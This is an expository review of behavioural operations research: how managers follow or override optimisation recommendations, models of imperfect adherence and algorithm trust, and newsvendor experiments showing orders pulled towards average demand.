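# How Decision-Makers Interpret and Act on Optimisation Outputs: The Evidence from Behavioural Operations Research

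## Optimisation outputs and the people who use them

Operational research, or operations research in American usage, applies mathematical models to decisions in organisations. Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Research*, trace its modern form to Britain in the Second World War, where it began as support for early radar systems, and describe its later spread through manufacturing, mining and above all transport. One of its central tools is the optimisation model, which describes a decision mathematically in terms of quantities to choose, an objective to maximise or minimise, and constraints the choice must respect. A computer solves the model and returns a set of numbers, and very often a person then decides whether to act on them. Behavioural operations research studies what that person does, and more broadly how people behave when they build and use such models.

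### One decision in a printer factory

A small example from *It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025), an interview study of people who develop optimisation models, introduces the vocabulary. A factory makes colour printers, which earn $200 each, and black-and-white printers, which earn $70 each. The colour team can make at most 20 printers a day and the black-and-white team at most 30. Both teams need the same machine to install paper trays, and it can handle at most 35 printers a day. How many of each should the factory make?

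Write *c* for the number of colour printers and *b* for the number of black-and-white ones. The model is then:

- maximise 200*c* + 70*b*
- subject to *c* + *b* ≤ 35, 0 ≤ *c* ≤ 20, 0 ≤ *b* ≤ 30, with both numbers whole

The first line is the objective and the second holds the constraints. The optimum is the plan with the highest objective value among those that satisfy the constraints. This example is small enough to solve by hand. The tray machine is the bottleneck, and each place on it brings in $200 if used for a colour printer and $70 if used for a black-and-white one. So the factory should make as many colour printers as it can, which is 20, and use the remaining 15 places for black-and-white ones, for a profit of $5,050. The black-and-white team could make 15 more, but there would be no trays for them. Industrial models can have millions of variables and constraints, and nobody can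 check their solutions by eye.

Suppose the factory has a decision support system, meaning software that proposes a decision to a person who makes the final decision. Each morning the production manager sees the recommendation "20 colour, 15 black-and-white" on a screen. If the manager makes 18 and 17 instead one morning, that is an override, a decision that differs from the recommendation, whether or not the change was wise. Adherence is the share of recommendations that people carry out as given, so a manager who changes the plan on five days out of twenty has an adherence of 75%. Adherence does not measure how large the changes were or whether they helped.

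### When an override is a mistake

Measured by the model's objective, each swap of a colour printer for a black-and-white one costs $130. The manager made two, so the day's profit falls by $260 to $4,790, a loss of about 5%.

Suppose the manager has heard from the sales office that customers will take only 18 colour printers. This is private information, meaning something relevant that the decision-maker knows and the model does not contain. If the factory follows the recommendation, two colour printers go unsold and the plan earns 18 × $200 plus 15 × $70, or $4,650. The override still earns $4,790, which is $140 more.

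| Plan | Profit if every printer sells | Profit if only 18 colour printers sell |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation: 20 colour, 15 black-and-white | $5,050 | $4,650 |
| Override: 18 colour, 17 black-and-white | $4,790 | $4,790 |

In the table, an unsold printer earns nothing. If the factory also loses the cost of making it, the override's advantage is larger. Adding the constraint *c* ≤ 18 to the model and solving it again gives a new optimum of 18 and 17, which is what the manager chose. Whether an override is a mistake therefore depends on what the model includes.

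A manager's information about sales doesn't always justify an override, however. Suppose there is a probability *p* that only 18 colour printers will sell, and otherwise all 20 will. The override gains $140 in the first case and loses $260 in the second, so it raises profit on average only if 140*p* is greater than 260(1 − *p*), or *p* is above 65%. If *p* is 50%, the override loses $60 a day on average. An override can also be too large. If customers will take 19 colour printers, the recommendation earns $4,850, which is $60 more than the override, even though the manager was right that the model's plan had too many colour printers. The best plan in that case is 19 and 16, which earns $4,920.

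Ackoff and Sasieni made part of this point in their 1968 textbook, *Fundamentals of Operations Research*. They explained that an optimal solution is the best one for the problem as the model describes it, and that no model describes a problem exactly. They added that the solution would in any event be considerably better than the procedure it replaced. That is an empirical claim, and it is false for this factory if the old procedure was to ask the manager and only 18 colour printers sell that day.

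Some people do know more than the model. Churchman (1964), in *Knowledge and Action*, recalled a vice president of sales who used field reports, economic data and personal judgement to forecast a company's sales more accurately than any statistical method known to the researchers. Churchman still saw a case for the slightly less accurate statistical method, because the vice president would leave one day and the company would then have no way of adjusting its forecasts when conditions changed.

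A researcher who sees "20 and 15" in one column and "18 and 17" in the next cannot tell whether the override was a mistake or an improvement without knowing what customers bought. Scoring both plans on the model's own objective does not help, because the optimum by definition scores at least as high as any other plan that respects the constraints. A researcher who measures overrides this way will never find that a feasible override improved the plan. Judging the manager's decision requires a measure of success from outside the model.

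### Where the field came from

Operational researchers met this problem, and the cruder one of managers who ignored them altogether, decades before the study of it had a name. Dutton and Walton (1964), in *Operational Research and the Behavioural Sciences*, complained that a field that existed to solve managers' problems had paid "scant attention" to research on behaviour. Churchman, at Berkeley, had gathered some evidence of the consequences. Graduate students wrote to the researchers whose cases had appeared in the first six years of the journal *Operations Research*, and asked how far management had carried out the recommendations. They did not find sufficient evidence in any case that management had accepted them. Some firms may have adopted a plan without anyone documenting it, so this is weaker than a finding of rejection, but it is still striking for a field that promoted itself as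 practical.

Churchman's other evidence came from experiments he ran with Philburn Ratoosh, in which groups of five ran a small simulated firm. Their instructions contained everything they needed to work out the right policy, and in some groups one member had done the analysis beforehand and was assigned to persuade the rest. Almost none of the groups accepted the recommendation. The experimenters tried presenting it in graphs, simple arithmetic, ordinary prose and more complicated mathematics, and giving it in pieces and all at once. They found no evidence that any of this made a difference.

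Because the instructions were complete, the recommendation was correct and nobody had private information that could justify refusing it, which rules out the printer manager's excuse. Churchman attributed the failure to inattention, saying that the players quickly formed coalitions and were then too busy with one another to consider what the analyst had to say.

Churchman and Schainblatt (1965), in *The Researcher and The Manager*, made the "problem of implementation" a research topic. The problem is what the scientist and the manager must each do for the manager to use the scientist's results. They distinguished four relationships between the two. Evan (1965), in *Commentary*, thought the most common was probably "separate function", in which the two work apart, the researcher submits proposals to the manager, and each holds a stereotype of the other. In the "communication" relationship,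 the manager knows enough science to follow the work. In the "persuasion" relationship, the researcher serves the manager as a professional serves a client. Churchman and Schainblatt favoured the fourth, "mutual understanding", which Evan considered very rare.

They argued that politics and unconscious resistance stop managers from using research, and that researchers and managers should first examine these forces in themselves. Bennis (1965), in a *Commentary*, admired the thesis but thought the evidence for it was insufficient. He also doubted that self-analysis was a practical remedy, because he had seen many researchers and managers work together productively without understanding each other this deeply. He thought trust and honest communication might be enough. Evan criticised the methods used to study the question. He knew of possibly one laboratory study, by Churchman and Ratoosh,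 and wanted more of them, along with surveys of real firms, to prepare for field experiments.

The debate continued into the 1980s and then dwindled. During it, some of the field's founders became harsher critics. Ackoff, co-author of the 1968 textbook, argued in *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979) that the discipline's concept and practice of optimisation were deficient and that the whole field should be reconceived.

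The field's present name dates from 2013. Economics and finance had developed behavioural branches by then, and operations management had been using the label "behavioral operations" for some years. In *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen (2013) defined the subject as the study of behavioural aspects of using operational research methods "in modeling, problem solving and decision support". They argued that the discipline had concentrated on checking whether models were valid, on the hidden assumption that a valid model would also produce a valid process, and had neglected the people in that process, both the experts and the owners of the problem. To illustrate this, they used a well-known set of puzzles about how quantities accumulate over time, and got opposite results depending on how they described the situation, phrased the questions and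 used graphs.

Researchers were receptive to the proposal. In *Behavioural operational research*, their editorial to a special issue of the *European Journal of Operational Research*, Franco and Hämäläinen (2015) credited the 2013 paper with bringing scattered work together and reported 86 proposals for the issue. They called the movement a resurgence and traced it to the arguments of the 1960s and 1970s.

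### Modelling behaviour and studying the use of models

Franco and Hämäläinen described two streams of work that share the name, rather than imposing a single definition. One uses operational research methods to model how people behave. In the printer factory, researchers might simulate customers who buy a black-and-white printer when the colour ones run out, or assembly workers who slow down late in a shift. This work has a long history, and its purpose is to make the model of the factory more accurate. The other examines what people do when they use operational research to solve a problem, such as what the manager does on seeing "20 and 15" on the screen, and why.

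This section covers only the study of model use. The boundary between this work and behavioural modelling has sharpened since 2015. In their entry for the survey by Petropoulos and colleagues, Franco and Hämäläinen reserve the name "behavioural OR" for the study of people in settings that operational research supports, and treat behavioural modelling as a separate tradition. The literature is still small. In *Taking stock of behavioural OR*, Franco, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2021) found 79 behavioural OR studies among 4,677 papers in the discipline's main journals.

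Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from a neighbouring field, behavioural operations management. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) traces that field to the observation that people who run supply chains and other operations often depart from what standard economic and mathematical models prescribe, and says it draws heavily on psychology and behavioural economics. Its researchers have spent years studying how much stock people order when they don't know what demand will be, a question very close to the printer manager's. The two fields differ more in their journals and emphasis than in what they can teach about a manager who receives a recommendation, so from here on "behavioural operations research" covers the relevant parts of both.

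### Two halves of one question

The printer manager's override happened downstream, which is the stage after the model has produced its output. In this stage the manager reads the recommendation, trusts it or doesn't, and may change it before the factory carries out the result. The cause of the override was upstream, which is the stage before the output. There the model developer chose the problem, collected the data, wrote down the objective and three capacity limits, and built and tested the model. The developer left out the limit on colour sales, perhaps because they never spoke to the sales office.

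The downstream half of the question is what people do with recommendations, why they do it, and whether the organisation ends up better or worse off. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) summarises field and experimental work in which managers and workers frequently deviated from algorithmic recommendations, to a degree that depended on the task and on their discretion, beliefs and incentives. The upstream half is how developers decide what goes into a model. Hämäläinen and his co-authors put model building at the top of their list of research topics in 2013, but twelve years later Lawless and colleagues still described it as underexplored compared with the downstream work.

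In laboratory experiments on the downstream half, the experimenter sets the rules of the task, knows which decision is best on average, and can keep private information out, so a participant's departure from a good recommendation counts as an error. Field experiments test recommendations in working companies, where employees may have information that the software lacks, and compare what happens when people have more or less freedom to override. Company records cover many more decisions made under ordinary conditions, but they make it harder to establish why someone changed a plan or what would have happened otherwise. Reports from organisations that resisted an optimised plan give reasons, but usually for one case at a time and often from the modellers' side of the dispute. Evidence on the upstream half is thinner and consists largely of interviews in which developers describe their own projects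 after the fact.

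## Theories of how people act on a recommendation

The printer manager overrode the software because of news from the sales office. Other managers override out of habit or because they doubt the software, and some follow recommendations they disagree with because they fear being blamed if they don't. The reason rarely shows in the decisions, so some theorists model only how often people follow advice. Others start from one cause and work out which decisions it would produce. Under either approach, the best recommendation can differ from the best decision, so simply displaying the optimum can make things worse.

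### Following the advice some of the time

Most optimisation models assume that people will carry out the solution. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, drop this assumption. In their model a person has an established way of deciding, the baseline policy, and an algorithm recommends a different policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation that can arise. The person follows the recommendation with probability θ (theta) and otherwise does what they have always done. What they do in practice is a mixture:

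effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

The formula mixes the probabilities of each choice rather than averaging the quantities. Suppose the printer manager's habit is to make 18 colour printers, the software recommends 20, and θ is 0.5. The manager makes 20 on about half the days and 18 on the others. A manager who gave the advice a constant weight of 0.5, as some researchers assume people do with a constant weight for inventory orders, would make 19 every day. Daily production records would show which description is right.

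θ also differs from measured adherence. On some days the recommendation matches the habit, and nobody can tell from the records whether the manager followed the software or would have made the same choice anyway. If the two match on 40% of days and θ is 0.5, the records show an adherence of 70%.

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the system is in some state, such as "machine worn but working". The person chooses an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The person aims to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for slightly less.

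### A plan that fails if people follow only half of it

Suppose a small workshop orders parts from a local supplier every Monday and earns $6,000 in a normal week. An algorithm finds a better plan, which is to skip the Monday order and send a van to a cheaper supplier in another city on Tuesday. The workshop then earns $10,000. If it skips the order and nobody sends the van, it has no parts and earns nothing. The owner has no habit of sending a van on Tuesdays, because the parts have always arrived by then.

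Each day the owner follows the recommendation with probability θ. The owner orders as usual on Monday with probability 1 − θ and earns 6. The owner follows both steps with probability θ² and earns 10, and otherwise follows only the Monday step and earns nothing. The plan therefore earns 10θ² + 6(1 − θ) on average, which is more than the 6 from ordering as usual only when θ is above 0.6.

The algorithm could also recommend a compromise of ordering some of the parts on Monday and sending the van for the rest. Say this earns 8 if the owner follows both steps and 5 if the van never goes.

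| θ | Recommend the usual order | Recommend the compromise | Recommend the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 5.93 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 5.97 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.25 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7.12 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The best recommendation is the usual order when θ is below a third, the compromise when θ is between a third and about 0.71, and the cheapest plan above that. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, in general, the best recommendation stays the same over a range of θ and then jumps to a different one, and that it is the ordinary optimum when θ is close enough to 1.

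They also prove that, for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which recommending the ordinary optimum does worse than the old habit by an arbitrarily large amount. As in the workshop, the optimum leads the person into situations that their habits never used to reach, and the person then reverts to a habit that works badly there. The example they give is a doctor who starts a newly introduced treatment and isn't used to managing it.

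The last column of the table also shows that more adherence can lower average earnings. If a training course raised θ from 0.1 to 0.3 and the algorithm kept recommending the cheapest plan, the workshop's average earnings would fall from 5.5 to 5.1. This can't happen if the algorithm adjusts its advice to θ, since the best achievable result never falls as θ rises.

### Finding the best advice

The problem is no harder to solve than an ordinary Markov decision process. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet treat each recommendation as a lottery. The recommended action happens with probability θ and the habitual action with probability 1 − θ, each with its usual reward and consequences. These mixed rewards and probabilities define a new Markov decision process in which the choices are recommendations, and standard algorithms solve it. In the workshop, recommending on Tuesday that the owner send the van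 is worth 10θ, because the owner follows the recommendation only with probability θ. Recommending on Monday that the owner skip the order is therefore worth θ × 10θ + (1 − θ) × 6, which is the formula above.

The adjustment is unnecessary when today's action has no effect on tomorrow's situation, because imperfect adherence then reduces earnings but leaves the best recommendation unchanged. The printer software can keep recommending 20 and 15 at any θ if each day starts afresh.

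Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ran two simulations to estimate how much is lost by recommending the ordinary optimum instead of the best recommendation for each θ. In one, a manager decides when to repair a machine that wears out in stages until it breaks. With full adherence, the best policy is to wait through the four best conditions and repair from the fifth onwards. If the manager's habit is never to repair, recommending this policy loses up to 13.34% of the achievable return, but nothing once θ reaches 0.88. If the habit is to repair only after a breakdown, the largest loss is 4.01%.

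In the other simulation, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose of a drug for a patient whose health varies. The best policy gives low doses in the two healthiest states and high doses in the other three. Ignoring adherence reduces performance by up to 6.52% if the doctor's habit is always to give a low dose, 0.97% if it is a medium dose, and almost nothing if it is a high dose. A low-dose habit is the most dangerous because it leaves very ill patients undertreated whenever the doctor reverts to it. No people took part in either simulation, so the figures measure what a designer could lose if people behave as the model assumes.

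The main version of the model assumes that θ is constant across situations, recommendations and time. The model can easily be extended to let θ vary with the situation or with how unusual the recommended action is. A designer who knows only a range for θ should plan for the lowest value in it, because the resulting recommendation has the best worst case. Letting trust grow or shrink in response to the advice itself is much harder, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conjecture that this would be intractable for problems with many steps.

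The workshop result also depends on the owner deciding afresh each day. If the owner instead decides once, on Monday, whether to adopt the whole plan, the plan earns 10θ + 6(1 − θ), or 6 + 4θ, which is more than 6 at any θ above zero. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the ordinary optimum is then always the best advice. A company could check which version applies by counting how often owners sent the van in weeks when they skipped the Monday order. If they nearly always did, a designer who recommended the usual order to be safe would be giving up profit.

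It would also count against the model if people overrode a recommendation with something that was neither the recommendation nor their habit, or if their overrides regularly beat a recommendation that the designer believed to be optimal, as the printer manager's did. If the recommended policy really is the best, no mixture of it and habit can beat it.

### Learning how people respond

A designer often doesn't know what people will do instead of following the advice. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) replaces θ and the baseline with an unknown probability for each possible response to each recommendation. The separate probabilities matter because some ways of ignoring advice do far more harm than others.

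Suppose a car shows its driver a recommended braking level from 0 to 3, and 2 is ideal. Drivers who see "2" brake at 2 half the time and don't brake at all the other half. Drivers who see "3" brake at 3 half the time and at 2 the other half. If failing to brake causes 10 units of harm, braking at 3 causes 2 and braking at 2 causes none, then showing "2" leads to an average harm of 5 and showing "3" to an average of 1. The best recommendation is therefore 3, which is harder than the driver should brake, even though this is a single decision with no later steps.

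In Ma and colleagues' method, the designer knows the cost of each action but not how people respond to recommendations. The algorithm estimates the average cost of each recommendation from a log of past responses, correcting for random noise added to each record to protect drivers' privacy. When choosing which recommendation to look up next, it favours those with low estimated costs or little data. If the designer knows the maximum rate at which people ignore advice, the algorithm can rule out some recommendations before using the log. For example, suppose costs run from 0 to 10 and people ignore at most a fifth of recommendations. Recommending an action with cost 0 then costs at most 2 on average, while recommending one with cost 5 costs at least 4, so the algorithm can discard the second.

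They tested the method on a simulated driver following another car, with synthetic responses, and it did better than a system that ignored compliance. The method requires people to respond to recommendations in the same way while the log accumulates. This is doubtful for exaggerated advice, because drivers who keep seeing "3" when a gentle press would be enough may learn to discount it. If drivers respond differently to the same recommendation late in the log than early in it, the requirement is not met.

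### Seeing only some of the outcomes

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, study how people judge an algorithm when their own decisions determine whether they learn if it was right. In their example, a doctor uses a machine's recommendation to decide whether to perform a biopsy. The machine is either better or worse than the doctor, who starts with some probability that it is better. For each patient, the doctor combines both judgements, trusting the machine according to that probability, and performs a biopsy if the chance of disease is high enough. The doctor learns whether the machine was right only if the patient has the biopsy, and revises the probability only then. Similarly, a manager who makes 18 colour printers and sells them all doesn't find out whether 20 would have sold.

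A constructed example shows how this can go wrong. One patient in ten has the disease. The better type of machine correctly diagnoses 90% of both sick and healthy patients, and the worse type 80%. The doctor has the better type and trusts it enough to biopsy every patient it flags and no others. Out of 1,000 patients, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 sick ones and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones.

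Under Bayes' rule, each correct flag raises the odds that the machine is the better type by an eighth, because the better type flags 90% of sick patients and the worse type 80%. Each false alarm halves the odds, because the better type wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients and the worse type 20%. It takes about six correct flags to make up for one false alarm, and the doctor sees 90 of each. So the doctor loses confidence in the machine even though it is the better type. Biopsies of the 810 healthy patients whom the machine correctly did not flag would restore that confidence, but nobody does them.

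When confidence in the machine has fallen far enough, the doctor returns to personal judgement and biopsies some patients whom the machine didn't flag. Many of them turn out to be healthy, as the machine indicated, and the doctor's confidence recovers. The doctor then follows the machine again until false alarms lower that confidence, and the cycle repeats.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the machine is better, this continues forever if the share of cases that need action is at or below a cutoff, which is about 40% with the accuracies in the example. Above the cutoff, the doctor eventually becomes sure that the machine is better.

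A worse machine has its own cutoff, about 60% here. If the share of patients who are sick is below it, the doctor eventually discovers that the machine is worse. Above it, so many patients are sick that even the worse machine can build up a good record among those it flags, and the doctor may, depending on luck, end up convinced that it is better.

When people override good algorithms, researchers often attribute it to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the human alternative, especially after seeing it err. The doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model has no such reluctance and still keeps overriding a better machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan also analyse a doctor who mistrusts the machine and gives extra weight to personal judgement, and they find the same failures at moderate levels of mistrust.

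The result assumes that the doctor decides carefully about each patient but never performs a biopsy just to test the machine, and draws no conclusion about the machine from patients who don't have a biopsy. In the example, the better machine flags 180 patients in 1,000 and the worse one flags 260, so a doctor who knew how common the disease was could tell them apart by counting flags. The model also assumes that the machine's accuracy never changes and that the doctor knows how accurate each type of machine would be.

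An experimenter could test the explanation by showing some participants the outcome of every case, including those on which they took no action. If they still overrode the better machine as often as participants with partial feedback, missing outcomes couldn't be the reason. In ESMT Berlin's press release about the work, *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), Gurkan recommends learning from machines "constantly, not just selectively". This is easy when somebody can check the neglected cases later, but much harder when checking requires a biopsy.

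Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite this endless wavering to support treating adherence as random, though the two models don't fully match. Their proof for random adherence requires a person's choices to be independent from one step to the next, but a doctor whose trust rises and falls will tend to follow the machine for a while, then override it for a while. A workshop owner in a trusting phase is more likely to follow both steps of the plan, so the cheapest plan could be good advice at a lower average adherence than 60%.

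### When a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

In the models so far, people follow the advice too little or misjudge its quality. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) considers people who follow it too much. A doctor can order a test, which is the safe action, or skip it, which is the risky one. Suppose a needless test counts as a loss of 1 and a missed disease as a loss of 9. The doctor should then order a test whenever the chance of disease is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

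McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal cost to being wrong after going against the recommendation. The cost may come from the institution, since a doctor who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a malpractice suit. It may also be psychological. People tend to judge results against a reference point and to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If the recommended action is the reference point, and losses count twice as much as gains, the doctor's threshold becomes:

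- 1/19, or about 5%, if the algorithm recommends a test
- 2/11, or about 18%, if it recommends no test

Suppose a patient has an 8% chance of disease, after the doctor has taken into account everything the recommendation implies about the patient. A test isn't worth its cost at that risk. If the doctor orders one anyway because the algorithm recommended it, the recommendation has changed the doctor's preferences as well as their beliefs.

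As this extra penalty grows, people follow recommendations more and use their private information less, so their decisions get worse on average. In the extreme case, a doctor who has much more information than the algorithm is too afraid of blame to act on it, and the recommendation does more harm than no recommendation. Without the extra penalty, a recommendation that people interpret correctly can never make their decisions worse on average.

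An algorithm that advises a doctor may need a different cutoff from one that decides alone. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the doctor and the algorithm each have a separate piece of evidence, scored from 0 to 1, and the patient is ill if the scores add up to at least 1. An unnecessary test costs 1 and a missed illness costs 9. An algorithm deciding alone would order a test whenever its score was above 0.1, which is nine times in ten. A doctor learns little from a recommendation that is nearly always the same, so the most useful rule for an adviser is to recommend a test when its score is above 0.5, even if the doctor feels no extra cost from skipping a recommended test. If the doctor is afraid to skip recommended tests, the cutoff should be higher still, so that the algorithm recommends fewer of them.

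The algorithm can also return "don't know" in the middle range. If this answer carries no blame, some version of the three-way advice always does at least as well on average as either the doctor or the algorithm alone. When the algorithm shows a risk score instead of an explicit recommendation, hiding the middling scores can improve decisions for the same reason, although it would only worsen the decisions of a doctor who faces no extra blame.

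The model assumes that the doctor interprets recommendations correctly and agrees with the designer about the cost of each mistake. If the doctor cares too little about missed diseases, pressure to conform may improve decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they saw it before forming their own view, and a study of bail decisions in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. These findings fit the model but don't rule out other explanations, such as people using early advice as a starting point and adjusting too little.

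A sharper test would give two groups the same information about each case but label one option "recommended" for only one group. If the groups made the same choices, the label would not have shifted anyone's preferences. The model also can't by itself explain why some managers override good recommendations, because its extra penalty only pushes people towards the advice. In a variant where people dislike any deviation, even one that turns out well, they would sometimes follow a recommendation they knew was wrong, which nobody would do in the main version.

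### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also misjudge how a recommendation relates to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information, receives an AI system's recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. One such error is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping sources as independent.

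The printer manager, whose override pays only if weak colour sales are more than 65% likely, could make this mistake. Suppose the manager starts at 50%, and a report from the sales office raises the probability to 60%. The software also shows a warning about weak demand, based on the same report. A manager who treats the warning as new evidence moves to 69% and overrides the recommendation, losing $20 a day on average. Correlation neglect would be the wrong explanation if managers reacted less strongly to a warning they knew came from the same report than to an independent one.

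## Laboratory experiments with inventory orders

The standard laboratory test for mistakes like these is the newsvendor problem, because its best decision is known. A newspaper seller places a single order for the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Leftover papers are worthless the next day, and customers who find none left buy elsewhere.

Many companies face the same problem. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, mention clothing retailers, who often order well before the season, and computer makers. IBM built $700 million of excess stock in one line of PCs, and in another year it missed more than $100 million of potential revenue by making too few of a different line. Neither case shows that a manager decided badly, because a sensible order can still turn out wrong. In an experiment, the researcher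 can compare the order with the best one given what was known at the time.

### The best order

Suppose each paper costs *c* and sells for *p*. One more copy brings in *p* if it sells, and the seller pays *c* for it either way. So it is worth ordering as long as *p* times its chance of selling is more than *c*. That chance falls as the order grows, because the last copy sells only if demand is at least as large as the whole order. The seller should stop when the chance has fallen to *c*/*p*. At that point, the chance that the order meets all the demand is:

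(*p* − *c*) / *p*

Researchers call this ratio the critical fractile. If the seller can return leftover papers for *s* each, the denominator becomes *p* − *s*, and the best order is larger.

In Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment, a unit sold for 12 francs, an imaginary currency, and leftovers were worth nothing. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. When a unit cost 3 francs, the ratio was 9/12, or 75%, so the best order was 225. When it cost 9 francs, the ratio was 25% and the best order was 75. At a cost of 3 francs, the 225th unit is worth ordering because it sells if demand is 225 or more, which happens 76 times in 300, so it brings in 3.04 francs on average. The 226th brings in exactly 3 francs on average, so it adds no expected profit.

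| Order | Average profit at a cost of 3 | Average profit at a cost of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 564 | 114 |
| 150 | 903 | 3 |
| 225 | 1,017 | −333 |

Ordering about 150 units, the average demand, is a small mistake when units are cheap but eliminates almost all the profit when they are expensive.

### What people order

Schweitzer and Cachon recruited 34 MBA students at Duke University and lost one student's data to a computer error. Each student placed 15 orders at each cost. For any order they were considering, the software would show them the chance of selling out, the sales needed to break even and the range of possible profits. After each round, they saw the demand and what they had earned.

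The average order was 177 at a cost of 3 and 134 at a cost of 9. The students moved in the right direction from 150, but only about a third of the way to the best order at the lower cost and less than a quarter of the way at the higher cost. At a cost of 3, an order of 177 earns about 969 francs on average, 5% less than the best order, and at a cost of 9, an order of 134 earns about 45 francs, 60% less than the best order. The students' real losses were somewhat larger, because their orders varied around these averages.

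The students' orders did not improve over the 15 rounds. Three students first ordered exactly 75 at the higher cost, and two of them later raised their orders. Four first ordered exactly 225 at the lower cost, and two of them later reduced their orders.

Researchers call this pattern the pull to centre. In *Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem”*, Davis and Flicker (2023) repeated the experiment in 2021 with 40 students at each of two universities. They used the original instructions and approximately the same sequence of demands.

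| Experiment | Average order at a cost of 3 (best: 225) | Average order at a cost of 9 (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Duke, original | 177 | 134 |
| Cornell | 196 | 131 |
| University of Texas at Dallas | 178 | 135 |

Zhang and Siemsen (2019), in *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments*, pooled 24 papers and confirmed the effect.

### Why orders drift towards the middle

Many obvious explanations cannot by themselves account for orders that are too low at one cost and too high at the other, because each predicts an error in only one direction. People who dislike risk, hate throwing stock away, or underrate the profit they lose on missed sales should order too little at both costs. People who hate turning customers away should order too much at both.

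Prospect theory can explain errors in both directions. It holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, so they may order too much or too little if a round can end in either a profit or a loss. Schweitzer and Cachon tested this by moving demand to the range from 901 to 1,200 units, where a loss is impossible. Even someone who orders 1,200 units at 9 francs each and sells only 901 makes 12 francs. If people count gains and losses from their current wealth, they should always order too little in this range. The 24 students who faced it ordered 1,093 units on average when 1,125 was best, and 1,022 when 975 was best, so their orders were still pulled towards average demand.

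All 44 students in this second experiment had studied the newsvendor problem in a course the year before. The 20 who faced the original range ordered 187 and 142, no better than the untrained students.

Schweitzer and Cachon were left with two explanations. One was anchoring, in which people start from a convenient number, here the average demand, and adjust too little. The other was that people dislike mismatches between the order and demand, perhaps because they expect to regret them. An order of 75 misses demand by 94 units on average and an order of 150 misses it by 75, so someone who dislikes mismatches will order closer to the average demand. Both explanations predict the same pattern of average orders, and the experiments could not separate them.

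Random error can also produce the pattern, as Rudi and Drake note in *Observation bias effects on level and adjustment behavior*, crediting work by Su. When the best order is 75, there is more room to err upwards than downwards. Someone who orders 75 half the time and otherwise picks at random between 1 and 300 will average about 113 without being drawn to the middle. Group averages are even less informative, because an average of 113 could mean that everyone orders about 113 or that half order 75 and the other half 151. In *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered*, Lau, Hasija and Bearden (2014) objected that researchers had tested the effect only on group averages, and looked at individuals instead.

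Another possibility is that people learn the wrong lesson from their results. Schweitzer and Cachon's students usually repeated their previous order, but when they changed it, they moved towards the last round's demand more than twice as often as away from it. Schweitzer and Cachon thought this too weak to explain the pattern. Bostian, Holt and Smith gave learning a larger role in *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect* (2008). In their model, people give too much weight to recent rounds and notice the profits they made more than the profits other orders would have made. Demand is usually above the best order when that order is low and below it when it is high, so recent experience pulls orders towards the middle. The model's predictions followed the data across their experiments, and the pull persisted when they doubled the payoffs and when people ordered less often.

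Experience can be misleading in Schweitzer and Cachon's game because an order that is worse on average can earn more in most rounds. At a cost of 9 francs per unit, an order of 134 earns more than the best order of 75 whenever demand is at least 120, which is 60% of the time. It earns at most 177 francs more in those rounds and up to 531 less in the others, so it is much worse on average. But over 15 rounds it still earns more in total about one time in five. At a cost of 3, an order of 177 beats the best order of 225 in 63% of rounds. A student who judged orders by how often they did better would order too close to the middle of the demand range at both costs.

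This can't be the whole explanation, because the students' first orders, before any feedback, already averaged 178 and 140. The mistake probably isn't specific to inventory either. Brokesova, Deck and Peliova (2022) designed a price-gouging game with the same mathematics as the newsvendor problem and found the equivalent pattern, which a dislike of waste or of empty shelves doesn't easily explain.

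### Whether experience helps

Davis and Flicker summarise experiments by Bolton and Katok (2008) in which the pull persisted despite several attempts to remove it. The experiments let people play 100 rounds, cut the choice to three possible orders, told people what every order would have earned, and made them keep each order for ten rounds so that they could see a fairer sample of its results.

Brokesova, Deck and Peliova had more success in *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* (2025). Their participants saw a new result every few seconds and could change their order at any time. With enough of this experience, the pull became much weaker or disappeared, and the improvement could carry over to the ordinary version of the task. Seeing many results for the same order seemed to help more than being able to try many different orders.

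In Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, Deck describes participants who saw hundreds of outcomes in a short time, compared with a few dozen in earlier studies. In slower experiments, luck can make a bad order look good or a good one look bad. The one-in-five chance that an order of 134 beats one of 75 over 15 rounds falls below 2% over 100 rounds. These figures assume that a person can compare both orders on the same days, and someone who sees the results of only one order at a time needs more rounds to tell which is better.

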